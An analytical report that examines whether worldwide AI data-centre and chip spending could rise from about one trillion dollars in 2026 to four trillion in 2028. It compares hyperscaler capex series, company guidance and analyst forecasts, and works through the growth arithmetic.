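# Could AI infrastructure spending grow from one trillion dollars a year to four trillion by 2028?

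## What the forecast says and which spending it counts

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres, buildings with their own cooling and a large electricity supply. Worldwide spending on the chips, buildings and power equipment has risen steeply since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and is roughly one trillion dollars in 2026. If it doubled again in both 2027 and 2028, it would reach four trillion a year. By comparison, all US businesses together were investing $4.3 trillion a year in offices, factories, machinery and software, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026).

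### Who spends the money, and on what

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on assets that last more than a year. The consulting firm PwC estimates that servers, chips, storage and networking gear make up 70% of data-centre capex in 2026, with the rest going to construction and everything else. PwC also estimates that operators replace this equipment every four to six years, so a site with a twenty-year life may need three to five rounds of it. Some of any future year's capex will therefore replace old machines without adding capacity.

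The industry measures data centres by the electricity they can draw, in gigawatts (GW, billions of watts), though sources differ on whether to include the power for cooling. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the dominant AI chip seller Nvidia, said on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (August 2026; Nvidia's fiscal years run about a year ahead of the calendar) that a gigawatt costs about $60 billion. About $40 billion of that would go to Nvidia for its newest systems. At Huang's price, one trillion dollars would build about 17 GW and four trillion about 67 GW.

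Five years earlier, Huang said, a gigawatt cost about $30 billion. So spending has risen partly because each gigawatt costs more, although each one now holds far more computing power. To compare computing power across chip generations, analysts convert it into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's older H100 chips that would do the same work.

The largest buyers are the hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centres, namely Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. They pay largely out of operating cash flow, the cash their operations generate before capex, and increasingly out of debt. But $40 billion of the $89 billion in quarterly data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported in August 2026 came from other customers. These include industrial firms, government-backed projects and neoclouds, which are newer firms, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rent out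 AI chips. Nvidia expects its neocloud partners to have 8 GW installed at the end of 2026, up from about 3 GW a year earlier.

AI developers, the companies that train leading models, rent much of their computing. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said on the same call that developers are growing faster than their balance sheets can support and lack the credit standing to secure data centres alone. They also have to commit early, because a data centre takes a year or two to build. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, warned on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that a company that orders a trillion dollars a year of computing, expecting a trillion in revenue, would go bankrupt if revenue reached only 800 billion.

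Renting makes it easy to count the same spending twice. When Anthropic rents from Amazon, Amazon records the capex and Anthropic records a running cost, so anyone who adds the two together counts the same chips twice. Hyperscalers also rent from neoclouds, sometimes through finance leases, which are long leases that accounting rules treat much like a purchase with borrowed money. If a neocloud buys the chips and a hyperscaler then reports the lease as capex, a total that includes both companies also counts those chips twice. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* reports that some companies include finance leases in the capex they announce and others leave them out, and it uses their financial filings to build a consistent series. Any total therefore depends on which companies and kinds of spending it includes.

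### Where the four trillion comes from

The $4 trillion figure began as the top of a range from Nvidia. On its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), in August 2025, Kress put spending on AI infrastructure at between $3 trillion and $4 trillion "by the end of the decade", and Huang called the same range "fairly sensible for the next five years". Neither made clear whether they meant a yearly rate or a five-year total. Nvidia sells the equipment and was speaking to its investors, so it had a strong incentive to give a high estimate.

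Huang's words sound more like a total. That reading fits badly with the rest of the call, though. Both executives put current spending at $600 billion a year, and five flat years at that level already add up to $3 trillion, yet Kress expected annual investment to keep growing. (Huang attributed the $600 billion to the top four cloud companies alone, which looks like a slip. Bloomberg's count, as Axios reported it, has Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spending $359 billion in 2025. Kress had described a wider group of buyers, "from the cloud to enterprises".)

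Kress removed the ambiguity three months later, when she spoke on Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) of $3 trillion to $4 trillion "in annual AI infrastructure build" by the end of the decade. Sharon Goldman's Fortune article, *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts trillions in AI infrastructure spending* (2025), also reported the figure as yearly spending across the industry.

In May 2026, on Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress repeated the range, saying "annually by the end of this decade". Huang then told an analyst that hyperscalers' capex was $1 trillion this year and "growing towards the $3 trillion to $4 trillion", but he didn't say by what year. He also applied the range to hyperscalers alone, with neoclouds, enterprises and governments as a second category on top, whereas Kress had applied it to all AI infrastructure. His $1 trillion was high compared with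 the figures Kress gave. Earlier in the call she had cited analysts who expected hyperscale capex to pass $1 trillion in 2027, and in August she put the top five companies at nearly $800 billion for 2026.

Nvidia's four trillion dollars is the upper end of a range for yearly spending in about 2030. Earlier forecasts for 2028 were much lower. In August 2025, Ben Reitzes, an analyst at Melius Research, reminded Huang of an earlier projection of about one trillion dollars for 2028, which Reitzes believed covered computing alone. (The transcript has "$1 billion", evidently an error.) A Barclays model also had capex peaking at one trillion dollars in 2028.

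In *Tech companies are spending an unprecedented $700 billion this year on AI*, published by Fortune in February 2026, Oreskovic (2026) calculated what would happen if five companies with a combined budget of nearly $700 billion doubled it every year. They would spend $2.8 trillion in 2028 and $5.6 trillion in 2029. Several hyperscalers were planning to roughly double their capex in 2026: Meta from $72 billion to as much as $135 billion, and Google from $91 billion to as much as $185 billion. Oreskovic offered the calculation as a reason to wonder how long such growth could last. Even this hypothetical growth would leave the five companies well short of $4 trillion in 2028.

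Amodei came closer to a forecast on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Doing the maths in his head, he guessed that the whole industry was building 10 to 15 GW of computing in 2026 and that this would roughly triple each year, to 30 or 40 GW in 2027, perhaps 100 GW in 2028 and 300 GW in 2029. Assuming each gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year, he arrived at "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029". His inputs give $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion for 2028 and $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion for 2029, so "multiple trillions" fits 2029 much better than 2028.

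Amodei also gives a cost per gigawatt per year, which is closer to a rental bill than to capex, which falls due when the data centre is built. Huang's construction price of $60 billion per gigawatt can be used to convert Amodei's sketch roughly into capex. Building 10 to 15 GW would cost $600 billion to $900 billion, which is about the right amount for 2026, and building 100 GW in 2028 would cost $6 trillion, well over the four trillion in question. But this assumes that construction triples every year, which Amodei stated as a rough pattern and did not argue for. He also said in the same conversation that if Anthropic wanted $10 trillion of computing from mid-2027, the world could not produce it.

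### What the world is spending in 2026

Companies have not yet published their fourth-quarter accounts, so every total for 2026 is an estimate. Each total combines spending already recorded with either guidance (a company's published statement of what it expects to spend or earn) or consensus (the average of financial analysts' published forecasts).

The narrowest of the common totals covers the US hyperscalers. The asset manager Vanguard puts it at about $777 billion, close to Kress's figure and to the analysts' consensus of $794 billion. Earlier totals were lower, partly because they covered fewer companies and partly because the companies have since raised their spending plans. In February, Axios reported about $650 billion for four of the hyperscalers. The market research firm TrendForce gets a higher total, $957 billion, by counting nine US and Chinese cloud companies.

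Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) puts worldwide AI investment at about $1 trillion, of which $581 billion is in the United States. The bank's economists started with the hyperscalers' capex and subtracted its 2022 level, because they think nearly all the increase since then has gone to AI. They then added figures for other listed companies in the AI business, in the US and abroad, and press-reported spending by important private companies. They left out finance leases where the accounts allowed.

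The economists acknowledge that some of these assumptions are hard to verify and that some double counting may remain. They checked the total against the profits of companies that supply the build-out, and separately against government investment and trade data. Both checks also gave about $1 trillion, which is decent support for the estimate. But another Goldman Sachs model, based on expected Nvidia sales and the buildings and power those chips would need, gives $765 billion for 2026. One trillion dollars is a reasonable round number, but it could be off by a couple of hundred billion.

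The choice of which spending to count affects the growth rate as well as the total. Suppose a company's capex grows from $100 billion to $180 billion, a factor of 1.8. If $30 billion in each year was unrelated to AI, the AI part grew from $70 billion to $150 billion, a factor of 2.1. A growth rate from one kind of total can therefore mislead when applied to another. This mistake is easy to make because the best growth data cover a few US companies, while the trillion-dollar figure covers the world.

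### How fast spending would have to grow

The growth factor, *g*, is one year's spending divided by the previous year's, so a factor of 2 is a doubling. If spending starts at *S* and grows by the same factor every year, then after *n* years it is

*S* × *g*ⁿ

Turning this round, the factor that takes *S* to a target *T* in *n* years is

*g* = (*T* / *S*)^(1/*n*)

and the time that spending takes to double, in years, is

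ln 2 / ln *g*

where ln is the natural logarithm. From 2026 to 2028 *n* is 2, so the required factor is simply the square root of *T* / *S*. From $777 billion, for instance, four trillion is 5.15 times as much, and the square root of 5.15 is 2.27.

| Starting point for 2026 | Yearly factor needed for $4 trillion in 2028 | Doubling time at that factor | Spending in 2028 if the factor is 1.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
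| $777 billion (US hyperscalers, Vanguard) | 2.27 | 10 months | $2.3 trillion |
| $957 billion (nine US and Chinese cloud companies, TrendForce) | 2.04 | just under 12 months | $2.8 trillion |
| $1 trillion (worldwide AI investment, Goldman Sachs) | 2.00 | 12 months | $3.0 trillion |

The worldwide total of one trillion dollars is the fairest baseline because Kress's range covered the whole industry. Using the hyperscalers' spending as the baseline makes sense only if one expects them to reach four trillion dollars by themselves, as Huang seemed to in May.

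The last column uses a growth factor of 1.72, which is close to recent experience. Epoch AI found that the capex of five hyperscalers grew 70% a year after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. At a factor of 1.72, $1 trillion grows to $1.72 trillion in 2027 and $2.96 trillion in 2028, about $1 trillion short of the forecast. Spending at that pace doubles in a little over 15 months, and the first twelve-month period with $4 trillion of spending would run from about July 2028 to July 2029.

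"Four trillion by 2028" could mean the annual rate of spending at the end of 2028 or the total for that calendar year. If spending rose smoothly by a factor of 1.72 a year, the annual rate in the last days of December 2028 would be about $3.8 trillion, which is arguably close enough. The calendar-year total is the stricter test, and the more practical one because most company guidance and analysts' forecasts are yearly totals.

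Nvidia's own forecast is for 2030, which requires much slower growth. Spending would need to grow only 32% to 41% a year to go from $1 trillion in 2026 to between $3 trillion and $4 trillion in 2030. Growth could slow from around 70% a year to around 40% and still meet Nvidia's forecast, but reaching $4 trillion in 2028 would require growth to speed up.

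## What company accounts show about growth since 2020

The hyperscalers have not doubled their capex in any year since 2020, though Vanguard's estimate for 2026 comes close. The table shows Vanguard's yearly figures.

| Year | Hyperscaler capex ($ billion) | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 97 | |
| 2021 | 131 | 1.35 |
| 2022 | 159 | 1.21 |
| 2023 | 154 | 0.97 |
| 2024 | 241 | 1.56 |
| 2025 | 416 | 1.73 |
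| 2026 (estimate) | 777 | 1.87 |

More than nine-tenths of the increase came after 2023. Five hyperscalers increased their share of capex in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from 13% in 2020 to 30% in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026).

The dip in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, seems to reflect changed plans and slow construction more than a lack of interest in AI. Amazon's capex fell from about $64 billion to $53 billion that year and Meta's from $31 billion to $27 billion, according to *Hyperscaler Capital Expenditure*, an anonymous compilation of figures from company filings. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* attributes Meta's cut to a change of direction towards AI, and notes that Google took more than a year to speed up its building. Microsoft, then OpenAI's close partner, raised its capex by 45%.

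Vanguard doesn't name the companies it counts or define capex, so the growth factors are less exact than they look. Platformonomics also gives $416 billion for 2025, but it counts only four companies, leaving out Oracle, and includes finance leases. The match is probably a coincidence, since their 2024 figures differ. Platformonomics gives $251 billion for 2024, which makes the growth factor for 2025 1.66 instead of 1.73.

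### The latest quarter

Companies have already reported about two-thirds of the 2026 estimate. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted over $515 billion of capex by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta in the first nine months. They spent more than $210 billion of that in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Oracle's capex was $28.5 billion in its latest quarter, which ended in August, up from $8.5 billion a year before, according to 凤凰网科技's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report.

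| Company | Quarter ended | Capex ($ billion) | Growth factor on a year earlier | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | September 2026 | 78.7 | 2.18 | Purchases and finance leases |
| Alphabet | September 2026 | 51.4 | 2.14 | Cash purchases |
| Microsoft | September 2026 | 45.2 | 1.30 | Purchases, including unpaid ones, and new finance leases |
| Meta | September 2026 | 34.9 | 1.80 | Cash purchases and repayments on finance leases |
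| Oracle | August 2026 | 28.5 | 3.35 | Cash purchases |

Together the five companies spent about $239 billion in the quarter, 1.94 times as much as a year earlier. That is an annual rate of about $950 billion. If their spending stayed at this level, their 2027 total would be more than a fifth above Vanguard's estimate for 2026. But four trillion dollars a year would mean a trillion every quarter, more than four times what they spend now.

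Growth in a single quarter is an unreliable guide to the trend. The four companies in Fitzgerald's count spent 22% more than in the previous quarter, a rate that would multiply spending by 2.2 over a year. But Amazon, whose spending rose 44%, accounted for nearly two-thirds of the increase.

Measured growth also depends on which definition in the last column is used, as Microsoft's results show. Its total capex grew 30%, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), while its cash payments for property and equipment more than doubled, to $39.4 billion, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). Microsoft attributed the gap to the delay between receiving equipment and paying for it, and to a smaller share of finance leases.

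Microsoft also shifted its spending toward short-lived assets, mainly chips and servers, which rose from about half of its capex a year ago to about three-quarters now. Spending on these assets nearly doubled, from roughly $17 billion to $34 billion, while spending on buildings and other long-lived assets fell from about $17 billion to $11 billion. Total capex rose by less than a third.

### How Epoch AI measures the trend

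Companies attach standard tags to the numbers in their quarterly and annual reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission so that software can read them. The research group Epoch AI built its series by using these tags to collect the same two items for Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle in every quarter from early 2022 to the end of 2025.

Epoch AI's figure includes cash paid for property, plant and equipment, and the value of assets acquired through new finance leases, which it counts in full in the quarter when the lease starts. For leases, Meta's own capex figure instead counts the instalments Meta repays on its existing ones, so a large new lease raises Epoch AI's figure at once but Meta's only gradually.

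Epoch AI had to reconstruct some of the data. Meta and Oracle don't use the standard tag for new finance leases, so Epoch AI inferred their leases from the leased assets on their balance sheets, and it acknowledges that this method may understate the true amounts. Alphabet didn't use the tag before 2024 either, but it described its finance lease costs as immaterial at the time. Where a company reported only cumulative totals for the year, Epoch AI subtracted the earlier quarters. It also matched each of Oracle's fiscal quarters to the calendar quarter it overlaps most.

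Epoch AI then added up the five companies and fitted an exponential trend to the eleven quarters from the second quarter of 2023, just after GPT-4's release, to the end of 2025. An exponential trend becomes a straight line when one takes logarithms:

ln *C* = *a* + *b* × *t*

Here *C* is quarterly capex, *t* is time in years, and *a* and *b* are the values that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the data (least squares). The yearly growth factor is e^*b*. Epoch AI's fit gives 1.72, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.66 to 1.78. Starting from one trillion dollars in 2026, growth at the two ends of that interval would bring yearly spending to $2.8 trillion and $3.2 trillion in 2028.

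The interval is narrow because the eleven quarters lie close to the line. It measures only how precisely past data determine the slope and doesn't include the chance that growth departs from the line after 2025. The line has held up well so far, as it gives $770 billion for 2026, close to Vanguard's estimate.

A wider count of 20 large cloud and internet companies, in Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025), also supports the growth rate. Their capex was 72% higher in the second quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, and also 72% higher over the latest four quarters than over the previous four.

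### How the answer depends on the years chosen

Unlike a fitted line, which uses every quarter, an average growth factor depends only on the first and last figures, because the ones in between cancel out. The next table shows the average growth factor in Vanguard's series from several starting years and extends each to 2028. The last column applies the same factors to the worldwide total of one trillion dollars, on the rough assumption that other buyers' spending grows as fast as the hyperscalers'.

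| Years used | Average yearly factor | Hyperscaler capex in 2028 | Worldwide spending in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2026 | 1.41 | $1.6 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| 2022–2026 | 1.49 | $1.7 trillion | $2.2 trillion |
| 2023–2026 | 1.72 | $2.3 trillion | $2.9 trillion |
| 2024–2026 | 1.80 | $2.5 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
| 2025–2026 | 1.87 | $2.7 trillion | $3.5 trillion |

Moving the start from 2022 to 2023 adds about $600 billion to the hyperscalers' 2028 figure, mainly because it removes a year without growth from the average. Spending dipped slightly in 2023, but this had little effect. If spending had stayed at $159 billion that year, the three-year factor would be 1.70 instead of 1.72.

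There is a good case for measuring growth from 2023, because the AI build-out had barely begun before then and no single growth rate describes the whole period well. An exponential trend fitted to all seven years would put 2026 at about $570 billion, some $200 billion below the estimate. However, the data from 2023 onward cover only the boom. The longer period includes a year in which the hyperscalers cut their spending, and they could do so again.

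Capex has also been taking up a growing share of revenue, which can't go on indefinitely. Poleg found in *Hyperscaler capex vs. revenue* that capex at the five hyperscalers has grown more than twice as fast as revenue since 2021. For Synergy Research Group's 20 companies, capex rose from under 9% of revenue in 2021 to over 16% in the first half of 2025.

None of these averages leads to four trillion dollars in 2028. A projection from the accounts reaches that figure only if growth keeps speeding up, as it has since 2023. The yearly growth factor rose by about 0.15 a year between 2024 and 2026. If it kept rising at that pace, to 2.02 in 2027 and 2.17 in 2028, the hyperscalers would spend $3.4 trillion in 2028. Applied to worldwide spending, the same factors give $4.4 trillion.

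However, some of this acceleration may be an artefact. If one part of a total is flat and another grows at a steady rate, the total grows faster each year because the growing part makes up more of it. Subtracting the 2022 level from Vanguard's series, as Goldman Sachs' economists did in their estimate, leaves $82 billion of AI spending in 2024, $257 billion in 2025 and $618 billion in 2026. On this measure, AI spending grows by a factor of 3.1 and then 2.4, so its growth has been slowing, although from a very high rate.

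Three years of data can't show whether growth in AI spending will hold steady or keep slowing. If AI spending kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, the hyperscalers' total would reach $3.7 trillion in 2028. If the factor kept falling in the same proportion as it did in 2026, the total would be $1.8 trillion.

### What the accounts leave out

The hyperscalers don't report AI capex separately, so splitting it from other spending is guesswork. This is hardest for Amazon, whose planned $220 billion for 2026 also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, Associated Press). Amazon publishes capex for its cloud division, AWS, which was $51.1 billion in the latest quarter, or 65% of the company's total. (Fitzgerald gives the share as 73%, which doesn't match his own dollar figures.) AWS capex grew 102% while Amazon's total grew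 118%, so capex outside AWS grew by more than 118%. Treating all of Amazon's capex as AI spending therefore overstates both the level and the recent growth of its AI spending.

Other omissions make the accounts understate spending. Meta owns only 20% of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost $41 billion in total, and it will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. Outside investors are therefore covering about $33 billion of construction, nearly as much as Meta's entire capex in the latest quarter. That money does not appear in Meta's capex during construction. Epoch AI's series also leaves out operating leases, which work like ordinary rentals. Leases enter the accounts only when they begin, and *Hyperscaler Capital Expenditure* cites an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that the hyperscalers had signed $662 billion of data-centre leases that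 had not yet started.

Payment dates cause a different problem. Amazon ended 2025 with more than $10 billion of infrastructure it had received but not paid for, so the cash will show up in a later period than the equipment. Customers can also pay in advance. According to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese account of Oracle's earnings call, the company signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts in its latest quarter and said they would need no extra capital from Oracle, because the customers prepay or bring their own hardware. For its fiscal year to May 2027, Oracle expects capex of $90 billion to $95 billion but a net cash outlay of no more than $70 billion. Such arrangements presumably explain much of the difference. When a customer brings its own chips, Oracle never records the purchase, and a private customer may not publish accounts.

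Renting chips can make a capex series too low or too high, depending on the contract. *Hyperscaler Capital Expenditure* describes Microsoft's deals with the neocloud CoreWeave as service contracts, so only CoreWeave records the chips as capex, and a series limited to hyperscalers misses them. Under a finance lease, Microsoft would record them too, and a series that covers both companies could count them twice. Some of Microsoft's capex does seem to be for capacity that other firms build, because in October it cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion when outside suppliers delivered late. A hyperscaler that moved from service contracts to finance leases would report faster capex growth even if it used no more chips than before.

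### A narrower count of AI equipment

The market research firm IDC avoids several of these problems by counting AI equipment instead of company budgets. IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026) puts worldwide spending at $153 billion in 2024 and $318 billion in 2025. The figures cover only servers and storage for AI, not buildings or power equipment, and servers made up nearly 98% of spending in the latest quarter. They include purchases by governments and ordinary businesses as well as hyperscalers.

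IDC's totals are lower than hyperscaler capex because they exclude some spending, but they grew by a factor of 2.08 in 2025, compared with 1.73 in Vanguard's figures. One would expect this difference if spending on AI equipment was growing faster than the rest of the hyperscalers' budgets.

In early 2026 the relation reversed, and IDC's total appears to have grown more slowly than the hyperscalers' spending. IDC puts first-quarter spending at $89.7 billion, about the same as in the previous quarter and only 33% more than a year earlier. At that annual rate, spending takes about 29 months to double. Fitzgerald's totals imply that his four hyperscalers spent about $133 billion in the same quarter. The figures in *Hyperscaler Capital Expenditure* add up to about $76 billion for those companies a year earlier, which would make the growth roughly 75%. The two sources may treat leases differently,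 however.

IDC says that demand has not slowed and attributes its low growth figure to a much higher base, since large buyers had stepped up their purchases during 2025. That may be right, but hyperscaler capex also had a higher base and kept growing fast. Perhaps a larger share of capex went into buildings that quarter, or companies were paying for equipment that IDC had counted earlier or would count later.

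IDC expects the slowdown to be brief. It raised its forecast for 2026 to $497 billion, 56% more than in 2025. After the slow first quarter, spending in the remaining three quarters would have to be about 63% higher than a year earlier to reach that total. Nvidia's sales make that plausible. In August it reported quarterly data-centre revenue of $89 billion, nearly as much as IDC's worldwide figure for the first quarter, although Nvidia's revenue also includes networking equipment.

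## Company guidance and analysts' forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Published forecasts of AI spending in 2027 range from $1.0 trillion to a little over $1.5 trillion. Fewer forecasts cover 2028, and those range from $1.2 trillion to about $1.7 trillion, less than half of $4 trillion. The hyperscalers have said little about 2027 and almost nothing about 2028.

### What the hyperscalers have announced

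Alphabet kept its 2026 capex guidance at $195 billion to $205 billion when it reported results on October 28. It also said it expected capex to rise significantly in 2027, according to Eastmoney's *谷歌Q3营收1276亿美元 AI烧钱更猛了 现金流亮红灯* (2026), a Chinese news report. Gerut (2026) gives a figure of $300 billion for 2027 in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* but doesn't say whose it is. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, put off giving further details, so the figure is probably an outside expectation, not company guidance.

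Alphabet's spending could get close to $300 billion in 2027 even if its quarterly spending doesn't grow during the year. Rijo (2026) calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet must spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026 to land within its range for the year. Four quarters at that rate come to between $252 billion and $292 billion. However, that fourth-quarter spending is still only planned. If Alphabet just repeated the $51.4 billion it spent in the third quarter, it would end 2026 at $183 billion, below its range.

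It's hard to turn "significantly" into a number. In October 2025 Alphabet announced a "significant increase" for 2026, but it didn't give a figure until February, when it forecast $175 billion to $185 billion, about twice what it spent in 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to IEEE ComSoc's *Alphabet's 2026 capex forecast soars*, analysts had projected $119.5 billion, which would have been a rise of about 30%. Another doubling would bring Alphabet's spending to about $400 billion in 2027, but "significantly" could also mean a much smaller rise.

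Meta expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, including repayments on finance leases, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). That is about double what it spent in 2025. Amazon plans $220 billion.

Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June and Oracle's in May, so their current plans already cover part of 2027. Oracle's guidance implies that its spending will fall. It spent $28.5 billion in the first quarter and expects to spend $90 billion to $95 billion over the full fiscal year, which leaves an average of $21 billion to $22 billion for each of the other three quarters, about 25% less than in the first.

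Oracle said at an investor day on October 28 that its capex would peak within the next few years, Eastmoney reported. Oracle spends the least of the five companies, so a peak there would have little effect on the total, but the other four would have to grow even faster for the group's spending to keep doubling.

### Forecasts for 2027

TrendForce has the highest forecast of company capex. On October 14 it predicted that nine cloud companies would spend more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). The nine are the five US hyperscalers plus ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. TrendForce expects their spending to grow 60%, up from its earlier forecast of 50%.

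Much of this growth comes from higher prices. TrendForce expects AI server revenue to rise from about $479 billion in 2026 to nearly $920 billion in 2027, while shipments grow by only about 36%. Revenue per server would rise by about 41%. Some of that increase pays for the greater computing power of newer systems, but TrendForce also points to shortages of memory and other components, and to suppliers who want payment in advance.

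Higher prices bring spending closer to four trillion dollars without adding any computing power. Advance payments only move spending from one year to another. If companies pay in 2027 for equipment that arrives in 2028, they owe less in 2028.

S&P Global Ratings, a credit rating agency, expects AI infrastructure investment to pass $1.3 trillion by 2027, according to the title of Gibson (2026), *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*. The article doesn't break this figure down, but it is almost certainly a yearly amount, because the hyperscalers' capex since 2023 already adds up to more than that. The agency's report covers the five US hyperscalers and SpaceX. Its models generally assume that capex growth will slow from 2028 as AI revenue picks up. Because the slowdown is an assumption, it isn't independent evidence that spending will level off.

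The analysts' consensus is lower. Vanguard charts it at $1.1 trillion for 2027, $1.2 trillion for 2028, $1.1 trillion for 2029 and $1.2 trillion for 2030. The 2027 figure looks too low. The five hyperscalers' spending in the latest quarter was already equivalent to about $950 billion a year, so they would reach $1.1 trillion if their average quarter in 2027 were only 15% higher. Equity strategists at Goldman Sachs also think the 2027 consensus is probably too low.

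The consensus forecast for spending barely changes after 2027. Analysts may expect a plateau, but it seems at least as likely that they are carrying the 2027 level forward because the companies have told them so little about later years.

IDC's narrower forecast for AI servers and storage rises from $497 billion in 2026 to $1.08 trillion in 2029 and $1.21 trillion in 2030. If spending grew by the same percentage each year between 2026 and 2029, it would reach about $640 billion in 2027 and $830 billion in 2028.

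TrendForce's 2027 forecast of $920 billion for AI servers is about $280 billion, or over 40%, higher than IDC's forecast implies at a constant growth rate, even though the two firms' figures for 2026 differ by only about 4%. IDC published its forecast in July, three months before TrendForce, and may expect more growth in 2027 than a constant rate implies. Even so, the gap shows how uncertain forecasts are just one year ahead.

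### From Nvidia's expected sales to total spending

*Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026) presents the Goldman Sachs model behind the estimate of $765 billion for 2026. The model builds up from spending on chips, starting with Wall Street analysts' forecasts of Nvidia's data-centre revenue as of March 3, 2026. Lee and Greenbaum assume that Nvidia receives 75% of all spending on computing equipment, so they divide its forecast revenue by 0.75 to get the total for all chipmakers. For 2026 that total is $494 billion, which implies Nvidia revenue of about $370 billion.

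They then work out how much building space and electricity the equipment needs. They price all of it as if it were Nvidia's Rubin generation, at $80,500 per chip including its share of the server. At that price, $494 billion buys about 6.1 million chips. Each chip draws 3,000 watts, so together they need about 18.4 GW.

The model assumes that 15% of this capacity goes into existing buildings in 2026, which leaves about 15.6 GW to build. At $15 million per megawatt, the new data centres cost about $235 billion. New power supply at $2,500 per kilowatt adds about $39 billion. The published figures are $232 billion and $39 billion. (The model also assumes that cooling and other overheads add 20% to electricity use, but this arithmetic matches the published figures only without that addition.)

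| $ billion | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia data-centre revenue implied by the model | 371 | 496 | 606 |
| All computing equipment | 494 | 661 | 808 |
| Data centres | 232 | 300 | 353 |
| Power | 39 | 50 | 59 |
| Total | 765 | 1,011 | 1,220 |

Each dollar of Nvidia revenue corresponds to about two dollars of total spending. Huang's prices lead to the same ratio. Nvidia receives $40 billion of every $60 billion spent on a site full of its chips, so the site costs 1.5 times what Nvidia receives. A quarter of equipment spending goes to other chipmakers, which raises the ratio of total spending to Nvidia revenue to 2.

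If total spending is twice Nvidia's data-centre revenue, four trillion dollars of spending in 2028 would mean about two trillion dollars of that revenue, more than three times what analysts expected in March. Changing the other assumptions doesn't close the gap. For example, raising the assumed cost of data centres from $15 million to $19 million per megawatt adds only $94 billion to the 2028 total.

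A smaller market share for Nvidia would raise the total more, because the same Nvidia revenue would then imply more spending on other chips. Its share could fall because Google now sells complete systems built on its own TPU chips, as Rijo noted. But if Nvidia's revenue matched forecasts, its share would have to fall from 75% to about 23% for the total to reach four trillion dollars.

The model's result therefore depends mostly on the sales estimates it starts from, and those may already be too low. In August, Nvidia reported quarterly data-centre revenue of $89 billion, an annual rate of $356 billion. That is close to the model's figure for all of 2026, with half the year still to come. But even if Nvidia's 2028 sales were 50% higher than analysts expected in March, total spending would be only about $1.8 trillion.

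Lee and Greenbaum describe their work as a set of scenarios, not a forecast. They note that common estimates of $4 trillion to $8 trillion refer to investment over the next five years. Their own total for the six years from 2026 to 2031 is $7.6 trillion, so spending $4 trillion in 2028 alone would be more than half of it.

### Goldman Sachs' forecast in dollars

The economists behind the trillion-dollar estimate for 2026 at Goldman Sachs also published a forecast up to 2028, but as a share of economic output. They expect AI investment to rise from 0.9% of world GDP in 2026 to 1.3% in 2027 and 1.4% in 2028. To convert this into dollars, one can scale up the 2026 figure by the change in the share and by the growth of the world economy. If world GDP grows 5% a year in dollar terms, including inflation, then

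spending in 2028 = $1 trillion × (1.4 / 0.9) × 1.05² ≈ $1.7 trillion

The same method gives about $1.5 trillion for 2027. The published shares are rounded, so the figure for 2028 could be from about $1.6 trillion to $1.9 trillion. For the United States alone, where the bank expects the share to rise from 1.8% to 2.8%, the method gives about $1 trillion. On the same assumptions, $4 trillion would be 3.3% of world GDP in 2028.

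These economists expect spending to grow by about half in 2027 but only about 13% in 2028. They extrapolated from their estimates of current investment, which draw on analysts' capex projections. The bank's own strategists suspect those projections are too low for 2027. If they are, the figure for 2028 is probably too low as well.

The bank also tracks indicators that have tended to move before US AI capex does. They include imports of chip-making equipment into Taiwan and South Korea, surveys of purchasing managers, memory prices and the cost of renting AI chips. In August, all the indicators were near the top of their range since 2022. That is good evidence against an imminent slowdown, but the bank draws conclusions only about the near term.

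### The jump that 2028 would need

The table's last column shows how much spending would have to grow from each 2027 forecast to reach four trillion dollars in 2028.

| Forecast | Scope | Method | 2027 | 2028 | Growth factor needed in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | Capex of nine US and Chinese cloud companies | Market research | Over $1.5 trillion | – | 2.7 |
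| Goldman Sachs economists, August 2026 | Worldwide AI investment | Capex projections, extrapolated as a share of GDP | About $1.5 trillion | About $1.7 trillion | 2.6 |
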